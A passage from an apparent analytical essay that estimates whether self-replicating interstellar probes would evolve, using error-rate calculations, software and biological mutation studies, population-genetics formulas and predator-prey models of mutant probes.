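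- With three, nearly every bit survives, but the petabyte still collects a million or more errors.
- With five, the whole petabyte has about a 99.99% chance of having no errors.

He then added protection against larger accidents, such as an earthquake that wrecks a data centre. If each site has a 0.1% chance of such an accident per day and the owners replace any lost copy within a day, five sites give a 99.96% chance that at least one is always working. Five copies of each bit at each of five sites make 25 petabytes in all.

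The calculation answers trammell's question, but his objection still holds for any fixed number of copies. At the same error rate, the petabyte stored with five copies of each bit would have about a 63% chance of an error over 10^13 years, roughly the lifetime of the smallest stars. Seven copies would reduce this to about 5 × 10^-11, so longer storage needs only slightly more redundancy.

Adding more probes raises the expected number of errors, just as storing the data for longer does. If 10^11 probes each kept five copies of a petabyte for a billion years, the expected total would be about ten million errors. With seven copies of each bit, it would be about 0.0005. For 10^21 probes, nine copies would bring it to about 0.0003. Probes wouldn't need the five separate sites to guard against altered blueprints, because an accident that destroys a probe and all its data doesn't leave an altered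 blueprint behind.

Finnveden's starting figure looks reasonable. The corruption CERN found in its files comes to roughly 7 × 10^-12 per bit per day, about half his rate. But CERN's errors came in clusters, and his calculation depends on bits failing independently. It also assumes that somebody keeps supplying power and replacing worn-out hardware for a billion years, and that mistakes in the voting are negligible. A probe would have to do its own maintenance, possibly during a flight of thousands of years.

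In a follow-up, trammell asked whether a civilisation that devoted 96% of its storage to redundancy would be at a disadvantage against its competitors. Finnveden thought the disadvantage would be serious if all data were stored this redundantly, but small if only a few crucial files were. For a probe, the crucial file is the blueprint, and even 25 copies of a gigabyte blueprint would take up only about 30 gigabytes.

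*AGI and Lock-in* extends the argument to space settlement and concludes that, with enough error correction, expeditions too far apart to communicate could all keep their original goals. It adds that error correction ensures a computer stores data and runs programs correctly, but can't prevent an intelligent system that learns from changing its goals as a result of correct processing. A probe as intelligent as Wiley's could therefore learn something in one star system, pass it on, and have offspring that behave differently even though every bit was copied perfectly.

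## What share of errors gives a working variant

The viable fraction, f, is the share of undetected errors that give a viable variant. On average, a mission produces Nuf viable variants, where Nu is the average number of undetected errors. If errors are independent, the chance of at least one viable variant is about 1 − e^(−Nuf). This chance is small when Nu is well below 1/f, so if f is small enough, a mission can have thousands of undetected errors and still probably produce no viable variant.

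A variant counts as working even if it is no better than the original. A probe that copies itself 1% more slowly qualifies, though its descendants will probably make up a shrinking share of the probes. Nobody has measured f for anything like a probe, so any value is a guess informed by experiments on programs and living things.

### Four steps from an error to a variant

An altered copy is a viable variant if:

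1. it still runs,
2. it still builds offspring,
3. it passes the error on to them, and
4. the error changes how it behaves or how fast it spreads.

f is the product of four shares, one for each step. Each share covers only the errors that passed the previous step, so multiplying them is correct even when the steps are related.

The third step is needed even though u already leaves out errors that offspring can't inherit, because offspring run their own checks. If an altered blueprint happens to produce the right checksum, it will do so in every later generation, so the third share is close to 1. If the error got through because the parent's checking hardware was faulty, offspring with sound hardware will probably catch it, so the share is close to 0.

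Suppose, as a guess, that the four shares are 0.4, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.01. Their product is f = 10^-3. A galactic mission with 10^11 copies and u = 10^-9 has 100 undetected errors, which at this f would produce 0.1 viable variants on average. The table shows the effect of changing one guess at a time.

| Guess that changes | f | Expected variants | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10^-3 | 0.1 | 10% |
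| Still runs: 0.04 instead of 0.4 | 10^-4 | 0.01 | 1% |
| Passes the error on: 1 instead of 0.5 | 2 × 10^-3 | 0.2 | 18% |
| Changes behaviour or spread: 0.5 instead of 0.01 | 0.05 | 5 | 99% |
| Changes behaviour or spread: 10^-6 instead of 0.01 | 10^-7 | 10^-5 | 0.001% |
| Still runs: 10^-9 instead of 0.4 | 2.5 × 10^-12 | 2.5 × 10^-10 | Practically none |

The guesses for the first three steps can be too low by at most a factor of ten, because together they let one error in ten through. Even if all three shares were 1, the expected number of variants would be only one. Raising the fourth share to 1 as well could multiply that by 100. All four guesses could also be far too high, but a big enough mission may still produce variants even if f is low. With 10^21 copies and the same u, there are 10^12 undetected errors, and even the f in the last row gives two or three variants.

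### Random edits to computer programs

Software provides some evidence on the first step. In *Software Mutational Robustness*, Schulte, Fry and colleagues (2012) made random edits to 22 programs totaling more than 150,000 lines of code, including 14 from production software projects. Each edit deleted, copied or swapped pieces of a program, either in the source code or in the instructions that the processor runs. The researchers then ran the program's own tests, 23,151 in total across the programs. On average, 36.8% of the edits left a program that still passed, and in the least tolerant case 21.2% did.

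This share is surprisingly high for anyone who thinks of software as brittle. One reason is that a program can do the same job in many ways. A common sorting method, for example, splits a list in two and sorts each part separately. Reversing the order in which it sorts the parts changes what the computer does but not the sorted list. Faulty programs could also pass if the tests were weak. But Schulte and colleagues found only a limited connection between the pass rate and how much of the code the tests covered, and many of the altered programs still did what their designers had intended.

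So 0.4 is a defensible guess for the first step, at least for software. But the 36.8% isn't an estimate of f, because most of the surviving programs presumably behave as before in every way that matters and so fail the fourth step. Some of the programs that failed a test could also count as viable here, since a program can fail a test without crashing. For example, a probe that had lost its limit on reproduction would fail any test of that limit and go on reproducing.

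A second experiment gives some evidence about the fourth step. Schulte and colleagues planted bugs in 11 programs, made 5,000 altered versions of each that still passed the available tests, and then ran those versions on a test they had held back. For eight of the programs, at least one version passed, so it had in effect repaired the bug. Changes that keep a program working and also alter its behaviour in one particular way are therefore not always extremely rare, and changes that alter its behaviour in any way must be more common.

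These results may not apply to probes, for three reasons. The edits only rearranged existing code, whereas radiation flips individual bits. Passing a test suite is also much easier than surviving a few thousand years in space and then building a factory from an asteroid. Finally, each edit was a single change, while an error that escapes a probe's checks may be much larger. The checksums commonly used in communications catch any error that flips only one bit, so the errors they miss flip more than one. If each of ten changes independently has a 36.8% chance of leaving a program working, only about one program in 22,000 still works after all ten.

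### Mutations in living things

Biological estimates of the share of harmless mutations are similar. Schulte and colleagues cite an estimate that about 16% of mutations in fruit flies, and about 30% in humans and their close relatives, have effectively no influence on reproduction. Population size explains part of the difference, because chance more easily outweighs a mutation's small effects in a small population. An error that is effectively harmless among a few thousand probes might therefore be harmful among 10^11.

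Bacteria provide a rough measurement for one kind of useful change. In Luria and Delbrück's experiment, about 5 in a billion new bacteria acquired resistance to the virus. They used *E. coli*, whose genome has about 4.6 million bases. At 10^-10 to 10^-9 errors per base, between one in 2,000 and one in 200 divisions produces a mutation of any kind. Roughly one to ten in a million mutations therefore made a bacterium resistant.

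That share covers one useful change in one environment, so the total f for bacteria must be higher. It also comes from an organism that had already evolved for a very long time. Bacteria usually gain this kind of resistance through a mutation that damages or removes an existing surface protein to which the virus attaches.

### When one change is not enough

Some new abilities need several changes, none of which is any use on its own. If each required change gets into a copy undetected with chance u, and the changes are independent, the chance of getting m of them in one copying is about

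u^m

This overestimates the number of variants, because u is the chance of any error, and the chance of one specific error is much smaller. Even so, at u = 10^-9, the expected number of copies in a galactic mission is 100 with one such change but only 10^-7 with two. For a mission to the reachable universe, it is 1,000 with two changes but only 10^-6 with three. With 10^62 assemblers, it falls below one only when an ability needs seven changes.

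The formula assumes that each change has to escape detection separately, but when a checksum covers the whole blueprint, all the changes pass or fail together. If each specific change occurs with chance p before checking, the chance of getting m of them past a b-bit check is p^m × 2^-b, which is much larger than the (p × 2^-b)^m that separate checks would give. With p = 10^-15, a 64-bit check and two changes, the chance is 5 × 10^-50 instead of 3 × 10^-69. Neither will happen in a galaxy, but the second figure is too low by nineteen orders of magnitude.

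A variant that needs several changes is more likely to arise if they can occur in different copyings, as with the mutations behind cancer. This requires that a probe with only some of the changes can survive. Suppose 10^11 probes each have 10^4 copyings behind them, and each of two specific changes has a 10^-9 chance of occurring per copying. The expected number of probes with both changes is 0.001 if they must occur in the same copying and 10 if they can occur in different ones.

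Biologists call the sets of designs that make this possible neutral networks. *Augmenting Biological Fitness Prediction Benchmarks with Landscapes Features from GraphFLA* (2025) describes a neutral network as a set of genotypes (complete sets of genetic instructions) with about the same fitness, linked by mutations that have little or no effect. A population can drift through the network with almost no loss of fitness and may reach genotypes from which one more mutation does something new.

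*How many mutations does it take to evolve a new function?* (Farheen, Boroda and colleagues, 2026) simulated this process in networks of logic gates. Each network had two inputs and one output. It started out computing NAND, which is off only when both inputs are on, and had to evolve to compute AND, which is on only when both inputs are on. Each mutation moved one randomly chosen wire. The simulation ran 500 times at each network size, from 5 to 1,000 gates.

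The networks needed at most four beneficial changes, whatever their size. But the total number of mutations before success grew almost in proportion to the number of gates, from about 46 with 5 gates to about 7,400 with 1,000, according to the formula that Farheen and colleagues fitted to their results. Nearly all the extra mutations did nothing, because they moved wires with no connection to the output. A galactic mission's 100 errors would be enough, on average, for the smallest network but far too few for the largest. The mission would also be at a disadvantage because its errors are scattered among different lineages, while in the simulation each successful change spread through the whole population before the next one came.

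The trend may not continue up to a gigabyte blueprint, which is far larger than 1,000 gates. The evidence on size is also mixed, since *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* quotes research in which populations of robots with larger genotypes reached higher fitness.

The number of changes needed for a new function varies. Farheen and colleagues cite an enzyme in which five mutations increased resistance to an antibiotic 100,000-fold, and another in which nine mutations changed the product it makes. The order of the changes can matter as much as their number. *Epistatic pathways in evolvable mechanical networks* (2024) examines every possible order of nine changes that together reverse a mechanical network's response. The effect of each change depended strongly on which others came before it. A probe is also a mechanical system, so a change that is harmless in one probe could be fatal in another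 that already has a different change.

There may also be very few routes from one working design to another. *Functional bottlenecks can emerge from non-epistatic underlying traits* (2025) describes protein models in which only one or a few sequences of mutations connect two large groups of working designs. These bottlenecks appear even in a simple model where the mutations' effects add up to a single trait and fitness depends on that trait.

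In 2003, Richard Lenski and colleagues showed how much the intermediate steps matter, using Avida, a computer system in which short programs copy themselves and mutate, much as in Ray's Tierra. Programs that performed logic operations earned extra processor time. Some populations evolved the most complicated operation when simpler ones also earned processor time, but none did when only the most complicated one earned it. A probe's designers would have no reason to reward such intermediate steps, although the environment might happen to favor them.

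### Losing a stop switch

Yudkowsky's *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* lists conditions for cumulative selection, the kind that produces complex adaptations. One commenter replied that a dangerous outcome might not need anything complex. In the commenter's example, somebody unwisely builds nanobots that replicate until a separate circuit stops them. If a mutation leaves one nanobot's offspring without a working circuit, those offspring can multiply without limit. No new ability has to evolve, because the nanobots could already replicate.

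The commenter is right that an error is much more likely to disable a switch than to create a new function. A switch usually needs all of its many parts, so many different errors can disable it, whereas a new function usually needs particular changes in particular places. Suppose a stop switch takes up 100,000 bits of a blueprint of 10^10 bits, and 60% of single-bit errors in it disable it without harming anything else. Then 6 × 10^-6 of all single-bit errors would produce a probe that can't stop, while only 10^-10 would change one specific bit. If every error instead flipped five random bits, about one in 10^48 would flip the five that a new ability required.

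With these numbers, a galactic mission with 100 undetected single-bit errors would be expected to produce 0.0006 broken switches. A mission to the reachable universe at the same u would be expected to produce six million. The resistant bacteria are a real example of the same imbalance, since there are many ways to ruin a surface protein.

The commenter's nanobots replicate unless something stops them, so a broken switch leaves them replicating. A designer can instead make the probe stop unless something allows it to continue. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* suggests using a checksum as this kind of activation key. Most damage to the key, or to the program that computes it, then stops the probe.

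The program still has to check whether the key is correct, and an error in that check could make it continue regardless. If ten bits control the check, one undetected error in a billion would break the restraint. The expected number of failures then falls to 10^-7 for a galaxy and 1,000 for the reachable universe. That is several thousand times fewer than with the original switch, but still too many for a mission to the reachable universe.

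Ellery's cap on the number of generations has a similar weakness if the probe contains anything that can reset its counter. Most human tumours get past the Hayflick limit on cell division by switching on telomerase, an enzyme whose gene nearly every cell in the body already carries. A physical limit is harder to break. If each generation uses up some of the parts a probe can't make, which Marinko calls vitamins, deleting an instruction won't produce more of them.

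### Making nearly every error fatal

A designer can also try to ensure that an altered probe never works. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* recommends designs in which small changes reliably lead to failure, and quotes Yudkowsky's explanation of why a designed machine might have this property. Evolution built every living thing through small mutations, each of which left something that worked, so organisms have other workable designs only a few small changes away. An engineer can go directly to a distant design with precise patterns that break easily. Random damage is then unlikely to produce another working machine, and even less likely to produce a better one.

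Results from software are some evidence against this argument. Schulte and colleagues made random edits to programs written by human engineers, and more than a third of the edits did no visible harm. Yudkowsky could reply that most of these harmless edits didn't change what the program did, which isn't evolution. Schulte and colleagues also suggest that decades of reuse and editing have made software tolerant of random changes, much as evolution does for organisms, so a program written from scratch might break more easily. Still, a designer who wants a brittle probe will have to make it brittle on purpose. Yudkowsky himself asks whether anyone has checked a replicator's design against the mutations it is likely to undergo.

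Von Neumann preferred a replicator's instructions to list construction steps rather than describe the finished parts. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* explains that changing an early step can transform the whole machine, while changing a late one makes a fine adjustment, which gives evolution a wide range of effects to work with. Describing the finished parts instead should therefore make a probe less able to evolve. The nanotechnology researcher Eric Drexler thinks that building a molecular replicator capable of evolution would be a separate and difficult goal.

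A more drastic option is to encrypt the instructions so that one flipped bit scrambles the entire decrypted output, a suggestion Yudkowsky attributes to the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation. A damaged blueprint then decodes to effectively random data. If the probe needed only 1,000 correct bits to run, the chance of random data having them all right would be 2^-1000, or about 10^-301. That is not zero, but even if all of 10^105 copies were damaged, the expected number of working variants would be about 10^-196.

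With some common encryption methods, a flipped bit in the encrypted file flips just one bit of the decrypted file, and with others it scrambles only a small block. The designer has to choose a method that spreads the damage through the whole file. An error-correcting code should go around the encrypted file, so that the probe repairs most errors before it decrypts anything. At u = 10^-9, a brittle design then loses only one extra copy in a billion.

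Encryption also avoids the weak point of the activation key. A probe can carry on if an error disables its key check, but if an error disables decryption, it can't read its instructions and builds nothing. Encryption protects only the encrypted file, though. If a probe decrypts the blueprint, damages it in memory, and then encrypts the damaged version for its offspring, the offspring will decrypt it successfully. Each probe therefore has to pass on the original encrypted file, as Yudkowsky's description requires.

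None of this helps with machine faults that copy themselves. By definition, such a fault leaves a probe that works, builds offspring and gives them the same fault, so the first three shares are 1 and f equals the fourth. If one such fault in a hundred changes how a probe behaves or spreads, f is 0.01. At a rate of one fault in 10^9 copies, the expected number of viable variants in a galactic mission is then one, ten times as many as in the first example. The fourth share could be higher, because almost any fault in a tool will make construction slightly faster or slower. But many of these variants would hardly differ from the original. A variant with the 10^-8 advantage in Yudkowsky's missing-atom example would need about 70 million generations to double in number relative to the other probes.

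## From one working variant to evolution

A viable variant starts as one probe, which can easily fail to leave any descendants. In 1922 the statistician Ronald Fisher found a way to calculate the chance that such a variant survives. *Fisher's historic 1922 paper On the dominance ratio* explains that he realised he could study a mutation's carriers separately from the rest of the population while the mutation was rare. In a population of steady size, an ordinary individual leaves one successful offspring on average, and a carrier of a favourable mutation leaves 1 + s.

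Those are averages, and a single carrier may do much worse. If offspring numbers vary at random around a mean of 1.01 (a Poisson distribution), 36% of carriers leave no offspring, and a new variant whose only carrier is among them disappears after one generation.

### The chance of establishment

The biologist J. B. S. Haldane showed that a variant with a small advantage s has a chance of establishment of about 2s. A variant that is 1% better than the original therefore dies out 98 times in 100. Bürger (2026), in *Bounds for survival probabilities in supercritical Galton-Watson processes*, gives the exact rule behind this approximation. Let x be the chance that a variant's line eventually dies out, and p_k the chance that it leaves k offspring. With k offspring, all k of their lines must die out too, which has chance x^k, so

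x = p_0 + p_1 x + p_2 x^2 + …

The chance of extinction is the solution below 1. For Poisson offspring numbers, an s of 0.03 gives a 5.8% chance of establishment, close to the 6% given by Haldane's 2s. An s of 1 gives 80%, whereas 2s would give an impossible 200%. *Establishment and equilibrium levels of deleterious mutations in large populations* reports simulations of a population of 250,000, with 200,000 trials for each value of s. The chance of establishment was close to 2s when s was small and moved away from it as s grew.

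Probes may not have Poisson offspring numbers, because their designers would want every probe to build the same number of successors. *Haldane’s formula in Cannings models* gives a more general approximation for the chance of establishment, 2s/ρ^2, where ρ^2 is the variance in offspring number. Suppose nearly every probe builds exactly one successor, but 1% of a variant's probes build none and 1.1% build two. The variant's s is 0.001, yet its chance of establishment is 9%, compared with 0.2% under Haldane's original formula. Uniform replication therefore makes it easier for a slightly better variant to survive.

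### Why an expansion is more forgiving

In a growing population, even an ordinary individual leaves more than one successful offspring on average, so fewer lines die out. *Fixation probabilities in populations under demographic fluctuations* quotes a formula by Otto and Whitlock for a population growing at rate r towards a maximum size K. If the population has n members when the variant appears, its chance is

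2sK(s + r) / (sK + rn)

This is about 2(s + r) when n is far below K, and it is 2s when n equals K. With s = 0.01 and r = 0.05, the variant has a 12% chance early in the growth and a 2% chance at the end.

The formula works only when s and r are below 0.1, and a doubling population grows much faster than that. But Bürger's rule still applies. Suppose each probe launches two offspring and never launches again, and each offspring succeeds with probability p. The chance that a line dies out is then

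((1 − p)/p)^2

as long as p is above one half. (This is an instance of a point that Ellery takes from Ashworth: probes keep expanding as long as they replicate faster than they fail.) With p = 0.9, a variant with no advantage has a 98.8% chance of leaving a lasting line. A 1% advantage raises this to 99.0%. Even a variant with p = 0.6, which leaves a third fewer offspring than the original, has a 56% chance. Its share of the population shrinks, but its numbers grow.

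Establishment is therefore almost no obstacle while there are empty stars to settle, though the variant's position matters. *The rate of beneficial mutations surfing on the wave* (2011) examines mutants that arise far out in the tip of an advancing population. The original type hasn't arrived there yet, so the mutant only has to avoid early loss by chance. Once it shares the front with the original, its territory can also shrink through random shifts of the boundary between them. *Life at the front of an expanding population* (2008) calculates an "establishment length", beyond which a mutant's stretch of the front almost certainly survives. This length is greater for mutants with a smaller advantage.

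Most variants appear in the last doubling or two, when few empty stars remain. Growth helps these variants much less, so their chances of survival fall towards those in a population of steady size.

### How long a takeover takes

Once a variant is established, the ratio of variants to originals grows by a factor of about 1 + s in each generation. If it began as one probe among N, it draws level after

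ln(N) / ln(1 + s)

generations.

| Advantage s | Generations to draw level from 1 in 10^11 | From 1 in 10^21 |
|---|---|---|
| 10^-8 | 2.5 billion | 4.8 billion |
| 0.001 | 25,000 | 48,000 |
| 0.01 | 2,500 | 4,900 |
| 0.1 | 270 | 510 |
| 1 (double the output) | 37 | 70 |

Replacing the last of the originals takes about as long again, which doubles the total time. *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* gives 768 generations for a gene with a 3% advantage to spread, which matches the doubled time for a population of 100,000.

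These times rule out a takeover in the missions with few generations. In Armstrong and Sandberg's scheme, which has a lineage depth of about three, a variant that starts at one in 10^21 would have to outproduce the original ten-million-fold in every generation to equal it in number.

In a galactic mission of 37 doublings, a variant with double the output has time to catch up with the original only if it arises by about doubling 18. At that point it is one among about 260,000 probes and needs 18 more generations to match their numbers, which takes it almost to the end of the mission. Only about one in 500,000 of the mission's copies is made by doubling 18, so nearly every variant arises too late.

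Short hops give a depth of about 10^4, which would be enough for an s of 0.01 if every probe competed with every other, as the formula assumes. But a variant can't displace probes on the other side of the galaxy until its descendants get there, and at ten light-years per generation, the crossing takes 10^4 generations however large s is. A variant at the front could still take over the unsettled territory ahead of it.

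If probes keep replacing themselves for billions of years, most of the takeovers in the table have time to happen. A line replaced once every 1,000 years goes through 10^7 generations in the lifetime of a star like the Sun. Only the variant with an advantage of 10^-8 would need more generations than that.

### Price's equation and the conditions for evolution

Yudkowsky wrote his article against a common argument for inevitable evolution. The programmer Perry Metzger had claimed that limited resources, together with competitors that pass on their characteristics, are enough to produce selection pressure. Yudkowsky replied that one has to ask how much pressure, and used an equation by the population geneticist George Price. In its simplest form it is

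change in average characteristic = covariance(relative fitness, characteristic)

Relative fitness is an individual's number of offspring divided by the population's average. Covariance measures how much two quantities vary together, and it is small if either hardly varies.

To apply this to probes, score each variant 1 and each original 0. The average score is then the variant's share of the population, q, and the equation gives

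change in q = q(1 − q)s / (1 + qs)

With s = 0.01, a variant that makes up half the population increases its share by about a quarter of a percentage point in a generation, while a variant carried by one probe in 10^11 increases its share by only 10^-13. If an error helped every probe equally, no variant's share would grow, because relative fitness wouldn't change.

Yudkowsky lists what it takes for selection to build complex adaptations:

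- Entities replicate.
- Their characteristics vary substantially.
- Their rates of reproduction vary substantially.
- The characteristics stay correlated with reproduction.
- Offspring inherit the characteristics accurately over many generations.
- New individuals frequently make up a significant share of the breeding population.
- All of this continues through many rounds.

Corporations compete and sometimes spin off new ones, but he thinks they fail the test of inheritance, because a spin-off resembles its parent too loosely for an advantage to build up over more than a few generations. Probes with good error correction, by contrast, would pass on any characteristic almost perfectly but have almost no variation to pass on. If a rare error did get through, the error correction would preserve it in later copies.

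The last two conditions lead to his argument about running out of resources. Doubling can't go on for long. In *The Replication Bomb*, the biologist Dawkins says that two hundred generations of doubling would produce more copies than there are atoms in the universe. The usual estimate of 10^80 atoms would allow about 266 generations, but either number is tiny by evolutionary standards.

After that, selection needs deaths to make room for new individuals. Yudkowsky measures generations by the fraction of the population that is newly created, so replacing a tenth of the machines counts as a tenth of a generation. In his example, diamond nanomachines consume the whole Earth and then only reassemble a few pieces after an asteroid impact. He concludes that "less than 1.0 generations" might pass before the Sun dies.

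### Probes that wear out

This argument depends on diamond being durable. A probe with bearings, furnaces and electronics may need replacing every few centuries or millennia, so there would be the births and deaths that Yudkowsky's nanomachines lack. Whether this leads to selection depends on how the replacement works.

Part-by-part repair creates no new individuals. Building every replacement from a master blueprint does create them, but an error in one replacement ends with that replacement unless the master blueprint contains it too.

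Suppose instead that each probe copies its own blueprint into one successor, which replaces it at the same star. Errors now pass down the line for as long as the star shines. But every probe still leaves exactly one offspring, so relative fitness doesn't vary, the covariance in Price's equation is zero, and a variant can't spread beyond its own line.

Selection begins when probes compete to fill vacancies. Suppose 1% of probes break down in each generation before building a successor, and their neighbours fill the vacancies. A variant that fills twice its share has a selective advantage, s, of about 0.01. If probes could reach any vacancy in the galaxy, the variant would become as common as the original in 2,500 generations, or 2.5 million years at 1,000 years per generation. If probes could reach only stars within ten light-years, the variant would need at least 10 million years to cross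 the galaxy. In either case, a star like the Sun lasts long enough for hundreds of successive takeovers.

Yudkowsky's argument therefore holds for replicators that last almost forever, but not for a galaxy full of machines that wear out and compete to replace one another. A designer could try to prevent evolution there by programming probes not to settle at occupied stars, although an error might disable that rule too.

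### Where the next error comes from

Cumulative evolution requires both time and a new error for each further change. If a variant's line goes through M replication events, it will have on average Mu further errors, of which Muf will produce new viable variants.

A galactic mission with u = 10^-9 has about 100 undetected errors, but the earliest typically ends up in only about 128 probes, and the expected number of further errors among them is about 10^-7. Even an error in the first copy, which half the population would inherit, would lead to only about 69 more. With f = 10^-3, the expected number of second variants would then be 0.07.

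Further errors are even scarcer when Nu is far below one. M cannot exceed N, so even a variant that replaced every other probe would produce fewer than Nu further errors on average. If Nu is 0.01, the mission has about a 1% chance of a first error and, if one occurs, at most about a 1% chance of a second in the same line. The chance of both is at most one in 10,000, and many complex adaptations would take far more than two errors.

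Continuing replacement changes this, because it keeps adding to N. *Biological Evolution and Statistical Physics* gives the typical wait for an advantageous mutation that goes on to take over as

1 / (MUs)

generations, where M is the size of the population and U is the rate of such mutations per individual. Take 10^11 probes, with u = 10^-9 and f = 10^-3, and suppose generously that every viable variant has a 1% advantage. U is then 10^-12, and the wait is about 1,000 generations, or a million years. If those probes compete for vacancies, evolution is a reasonable expectation. With u = 5 × 10^-25, the calculated rate for a blueprint with a sound 64-bit check, the wait is 2 × 10^18 generations. Even the smallest stars last for only about 10^10.

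The calculation assumes that u stays the same, but the first error might damage the checks. The affected probes would then resemble what biologists call mutators, lineages whose mutation rate is much higher than normal. If a probe's offspring inherited a blueprint without a working check, their u could rise from 5 × 10^-25 to 10^-5, and they would need about 10^8 descendants to expect another viable variant. A mission of 37 doublings would produce that many only if the first error came within the first ten doublings, when there are only about 1,000 probes. A population that keeps replacing itself would have far more time to produce them.

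Losing the check also has a disadvantage. *Fixation probability of rare nonmutator and evolution of mutation rates* models a population of mutators in which each harmful mutation lowers an individual's fitness, to find whether a more accurate copier can take over. For probes the disadvantage would be slight, since only one copy in 100,000 would be faulty, and selection would take hundreds of thousands of generations to remove the line that lost the check.

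A broken check therefore makes later steps much easier, but the error that breaks it must first get past the original check. If Nu is 10^-6, the chance that evolution begins this way is still no more than one in a million. That is far higher than the chance of two or three independent errors, so a designer should protect the checking system at least as carefully as the rest of the blueprint.

Variation can also arise without copying errors if several civilisations launch different designs. A commenter on Yudkowsky's article pointed out that an initially very rare type of coloniser could come to dominate the frontier without becoming any more complex. If one wave travels 1% faster than another, it is 1,000 light-years ahead after crossing a galaxy 100,000 light-years wide. That would be selection among designs, and it would stop once the fastest design dominated the frontier, unless something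 kept supplying new ones.

### Predators and the advancing front

Most published work on evolving probes starts after these steps, with mutants already present. Much of it is about the predators that Chyba and Hand thought would slow the expansion.

The first predator might arise by losing a restraint, as with a broken stop switch, rather than by gaining a complex new ability. Chen, Ni and Ong (2022), in *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes*, suppose that probes recognise each other as "self", and that a mutant becomes a predator when this recognition fails. A whole food web would take much more than the loss of one restraint.

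Wiley argues that the predators could never catch up with the original probes. He assumes that probes can meet only in solar systems, because chasing another craft between stars at a tenth of the speed of light is impractical. The original probes fly outwards at top speed and stop only to replicate, and the predators have to stop as well. Predators that replicated less often might gain on the front in one direction, but they couldn't cover the others. He compares the two populations to growing discs, where the predators' disc starts later and always stays smaller.

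His argument shows that a predator can't stop the whole expansion, but he concedes that one arising near the front can leave a "predator shadow", a region beyond it that the original probes never reach. If enough predators arise on all sides of the homeworld, they can confine the expansion. And because a galaxy has an edge, perfectly lethal predators would eventually destroy all their prey if the prey were defenceless.

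Wiley adds that the probes of many civilisations could together still fill the galaxy, and that confinement requires an implausible mutation rate. A rough calculation supports the second point. About 17,000 stars lie within 100 light-years of the Sun. If ten predators were enough to surround an expansion of that size, about one copy in 1,700 would have to become a predator. At u = 10^-9 and f = 10^-3, the expected number of viable variants of any kind in that volume is about 2 × 10^-8.

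### Forgan's model of predators and prey

Forgan (2019), in *Predator-Prey Behaviour in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes*, asked what would happen to the numbers of each type. He simulated 500 stars in the galactic habitable zone, with fixed positions, and linked them into a network along which probes could travel. At each star he used the Lotka–Volterra equations, the standard description of predators and prey. Leaving out travel between stars, they are

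dR/dt = bR(1 − R/K) − dRP

dP/dt = gPR − mP

where R is the number of prey, P the number of predators and K the most prey that a star can support. Prey multiply at rate b and fall victim to predators at rate d. Predators multiply at rate g when they find prey, and die at rate m.

With no limit on prey, the two populations rise and fall in turn. Prey multiply, predators then multiply by eating them, prey become scarce, predators starve, and the cycle begins again. In Forgan's example, each cycle takes 8.6 million years. The formula Ellery gives for the period, 2π times the square root of the product of the two populations' replication times, yields 8.1 million years for the same rates.

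With a limit of 20,000 prey per star, the swings die down and the numbers settle at about 1,000 prey and 430 predators. The result was broadly similar across the network. When Forgan made travel between stars very rare, the network took 200 to 400 million years to settle. The swings continued indefinitely when he let the prey's growth rate differ from star to star. Many prey survived in every case, so he concluded that predation can't explain why nobody has seen a probe.

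A thousand prey at every star would be hard to overlook, even though predators have removed 95% of what the star could support. But this conclusion depends on the rates Forgan chose. In his equations, the prey settle at m/g, so predators that multiplied a thousand times as readily would leave about one prey probe per star. A real population that small could die out by accident, whereas in the equations it can fall to a fraction of a probe and recover.

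Forgan's model doesn't test whether predators would arise, because it starts with 1,800 prey and 1,000 predators at the first star and none anywhere else. The predators therefore leave that star alongside the prey, which also removes the head start that Wiley's argument relies on. Forgan also assumes that raw material never runs out, though he thinks a typical system would take too long to exhaust for this to matter.

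### Mutants that replace the originals

Chen and colleagues object that Forgan's predators behave too much like foxes, which starve without rabbits. A mutant probe could presumably still mine asteroids, since eating other probes wouldn't make it forget how. They therefore give the predators an income of their own:

dx/dt = αx − βxy − Bx

dy/dt = δxy − γy + Ay + Bx

Here x is the number of original probes and y the number of mutants. Mutants multiply from ordinary raw materials at rate A and die at rate γ. Originals grow at rate α and turn into mutants at rate B. The coefficient β sets the originals' losses to mutants, and δ sets the mutants' gain from eating them.

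If A is greater than γ, the mutants keep multiplying even when there are no originals left to eat. Eventually they kill the originals faster than the originals can replicate. Chen and colleagues find that the originals go extinct and the mutants grow exponentially, about as fast as the originals would have grown alone. The galaxy still fills with probes, but they are mutants. This happens even if B is zero, provided that some mutants exist at the start. If A is zero, so that the mutants can eat only originals, the cycles return or the numbers settle at a steady level.

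The model doesn't include space, so every mutant can attack every original, and the originals can't do what Wiley expects and escape by moving outwards. In the main example, about two mutants are enough to outpace the originals' growth. The run begins with 300 of each, so extinction is almost immediate.

Chen and colleagues also chose their mutation rate rather than estimating it. With α = 1 and B = 0.01, about one original turns into a predator for every hundred born. At u = 10^-9 and f = 10^-3, the chance of any viable variant is 10^-12 per copy, ten billion times lower. They say programs might correct errors but errors are unavoidable, and they expect new predators to replace the old ones repeatedly. Their equations show what a predator could do if it appeared, but don't provide evidence that one would, let alone a succession of them.

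Chen and colleagues also advise designers against a kill code that stops a probe from foraging when it no longer recognises its own kind. The code would tie foraging to recognition, so one mutation might alter both and produce a predator that eats only the original probes. The probe population would then get stuck in cycles and stop growing exponentially. Chen and colleagues recommend keeping the two systems separate and accepting that mutants may take over.

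This makes sense only if the goal is to have as many probes as possible, whatever they do. For a designer who wants the probes to stay faithful, a takeover by mutants is the worst outcome in the model. A check that stops a faulty copy from starting up would avoid the problem with the kill code, because the copy would never forage.

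## Shared faults and mistaken calculations

Suppose a probe carries ten copies of a 10^10-bit blueprint and accepts a bit only when all ten agree. If each copy has a one-in-a-million chance of getting a given bit wrong, the calculated error rate for the whole blueprint is 10^-50. This calculation multiplies ten factors of 10^-6 for each bit, which is correct only if an error in one copy makes an error in the others no more likely.

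A bug in the copying program might damage every copy in the same place. If one copy fails this way, the chance that the next fails too is close to 1 instead of 10^-6, so the extra copies add almost no protection. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and it happens in hardware too. Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* mentions an aircraft that crashed because a single mode of vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system.

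### The beta-factor model

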